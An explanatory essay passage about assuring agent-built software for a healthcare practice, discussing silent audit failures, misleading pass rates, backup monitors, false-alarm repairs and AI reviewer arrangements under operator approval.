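Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, found similar failures in a project that coding agents did build. The software handles notes, scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice. The person in charge, whom they call the operator, had no formal training in software engineering and couldn't have written the software alone. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed her twice and compared her account with six months of project records.

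She could test a new page herself on a private test site, but she had to rely on automatic checks to tell whether a backup was usable or an audit had finished. The worst failures were in these less visible parts of the system.

One audit stopped running without producing any failure. Jeon's repair wouldn't catch this because the gate counts its own cases, so it can't report a shortfall if it never starts. Something outside the audit has to raise an alarm if no report arrives by a set time. GitHub's "pending" status holds up a merge when a check hasn't reported, but a nightly audit has no merge to hold up.

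Another report calculated its pass rate only from checks that had returned a result. If ten of a project's 40 checks never ran and the other 30 passed, the report would show 100%, although only 75% of the checks had passed.

*Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) shows how much such omissions can change a comparison. The researchers had several agent programs write automatic checks for computer tasks, then scored how well the verdicts agreed with official ones, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. On one benchmark, a program called pi scored 0.671 on the cases its checks judged, the best of any program. But its checks gave no verdict on 67 of the 189 cases. When the researchers counted those as wrong, pi's score fell to 0.048, one of the lowest. Counting every missing verdict as wrong is harsh, but leaving them out would have made one of the least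 dependable programs look like the best.

Several of the healthcare project's backup monitors confirmed that backup steps had run, but not that a usable backup existed. Jeon's unloadable files would have passed a monitor like that. Restoring a backup on a schedule would be a much better test.

The most harmful failure was a false alarm, in which a monitor misclassified legitimate long-running work as a fault and disrupted the service by repeatedly trying to repair it. A check that only blocks releases can err on the side of caution, because a wrong verdict usually just causes a delay. Repairs triggered by a wrong verdict can do damage, so it makes sense to limit the number of attempts and then call a person.

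### Testing the tests

The operator told Ferris and Bonilla, "I don't trust a test just because it passes." She checked her tests by recreating a failure and confirming that the right test caught it, much as researchers use planted defects. This could mean corrupting a backup to see whether the monitor raises an alarm, or turning off an audit. The method covers only failures that somebody thinks to recreate, but it would have exposed both weaknesses.

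The project used AI reviewers in three ways. A separate agent that hadn't seen the coding agent's conversation reviewed each change before it reached the test site. Other new agents occasionally audited larger parts of the system and its records, looking for problems the normal reviews had missed. For difficult decisions, models from several companies answered the same question separately, and the operator weighed their recommendations.

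When a finding proved correct, the coding agent fixed the fault, searched for similar ones elsewhere and, where appropriate, added a regression test. Agents could also propose lessons for later sessions, but these lasted only if the operator approved them. She also approved every release, and the agents had no access to real patient data.

Ferris and Bonilla consider the reviewers useful, but they don't report how many faults the reviewers found or missed, or how many of their findings were wrong. The reviewers of changes and the auditing agents also came from the same model family as the coding agent, so they may have shared its blind spots. Without a comparison project, nobody can tell how many defects the whole arrangement prevented.

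Ferris and Bonilla compared the checks that had built up through incidents and reviews with 84 items from four public security references that the project hadn't consulted when it created the checks. The checks covered 69 of the items (82%). The models may well have learned the references in training, so this isn't strong evidence that they discovered the risks independently. The figure also shows only that a relevant check existed for each of those 69 items, so an audit that had silently stopped could still count as coverage.
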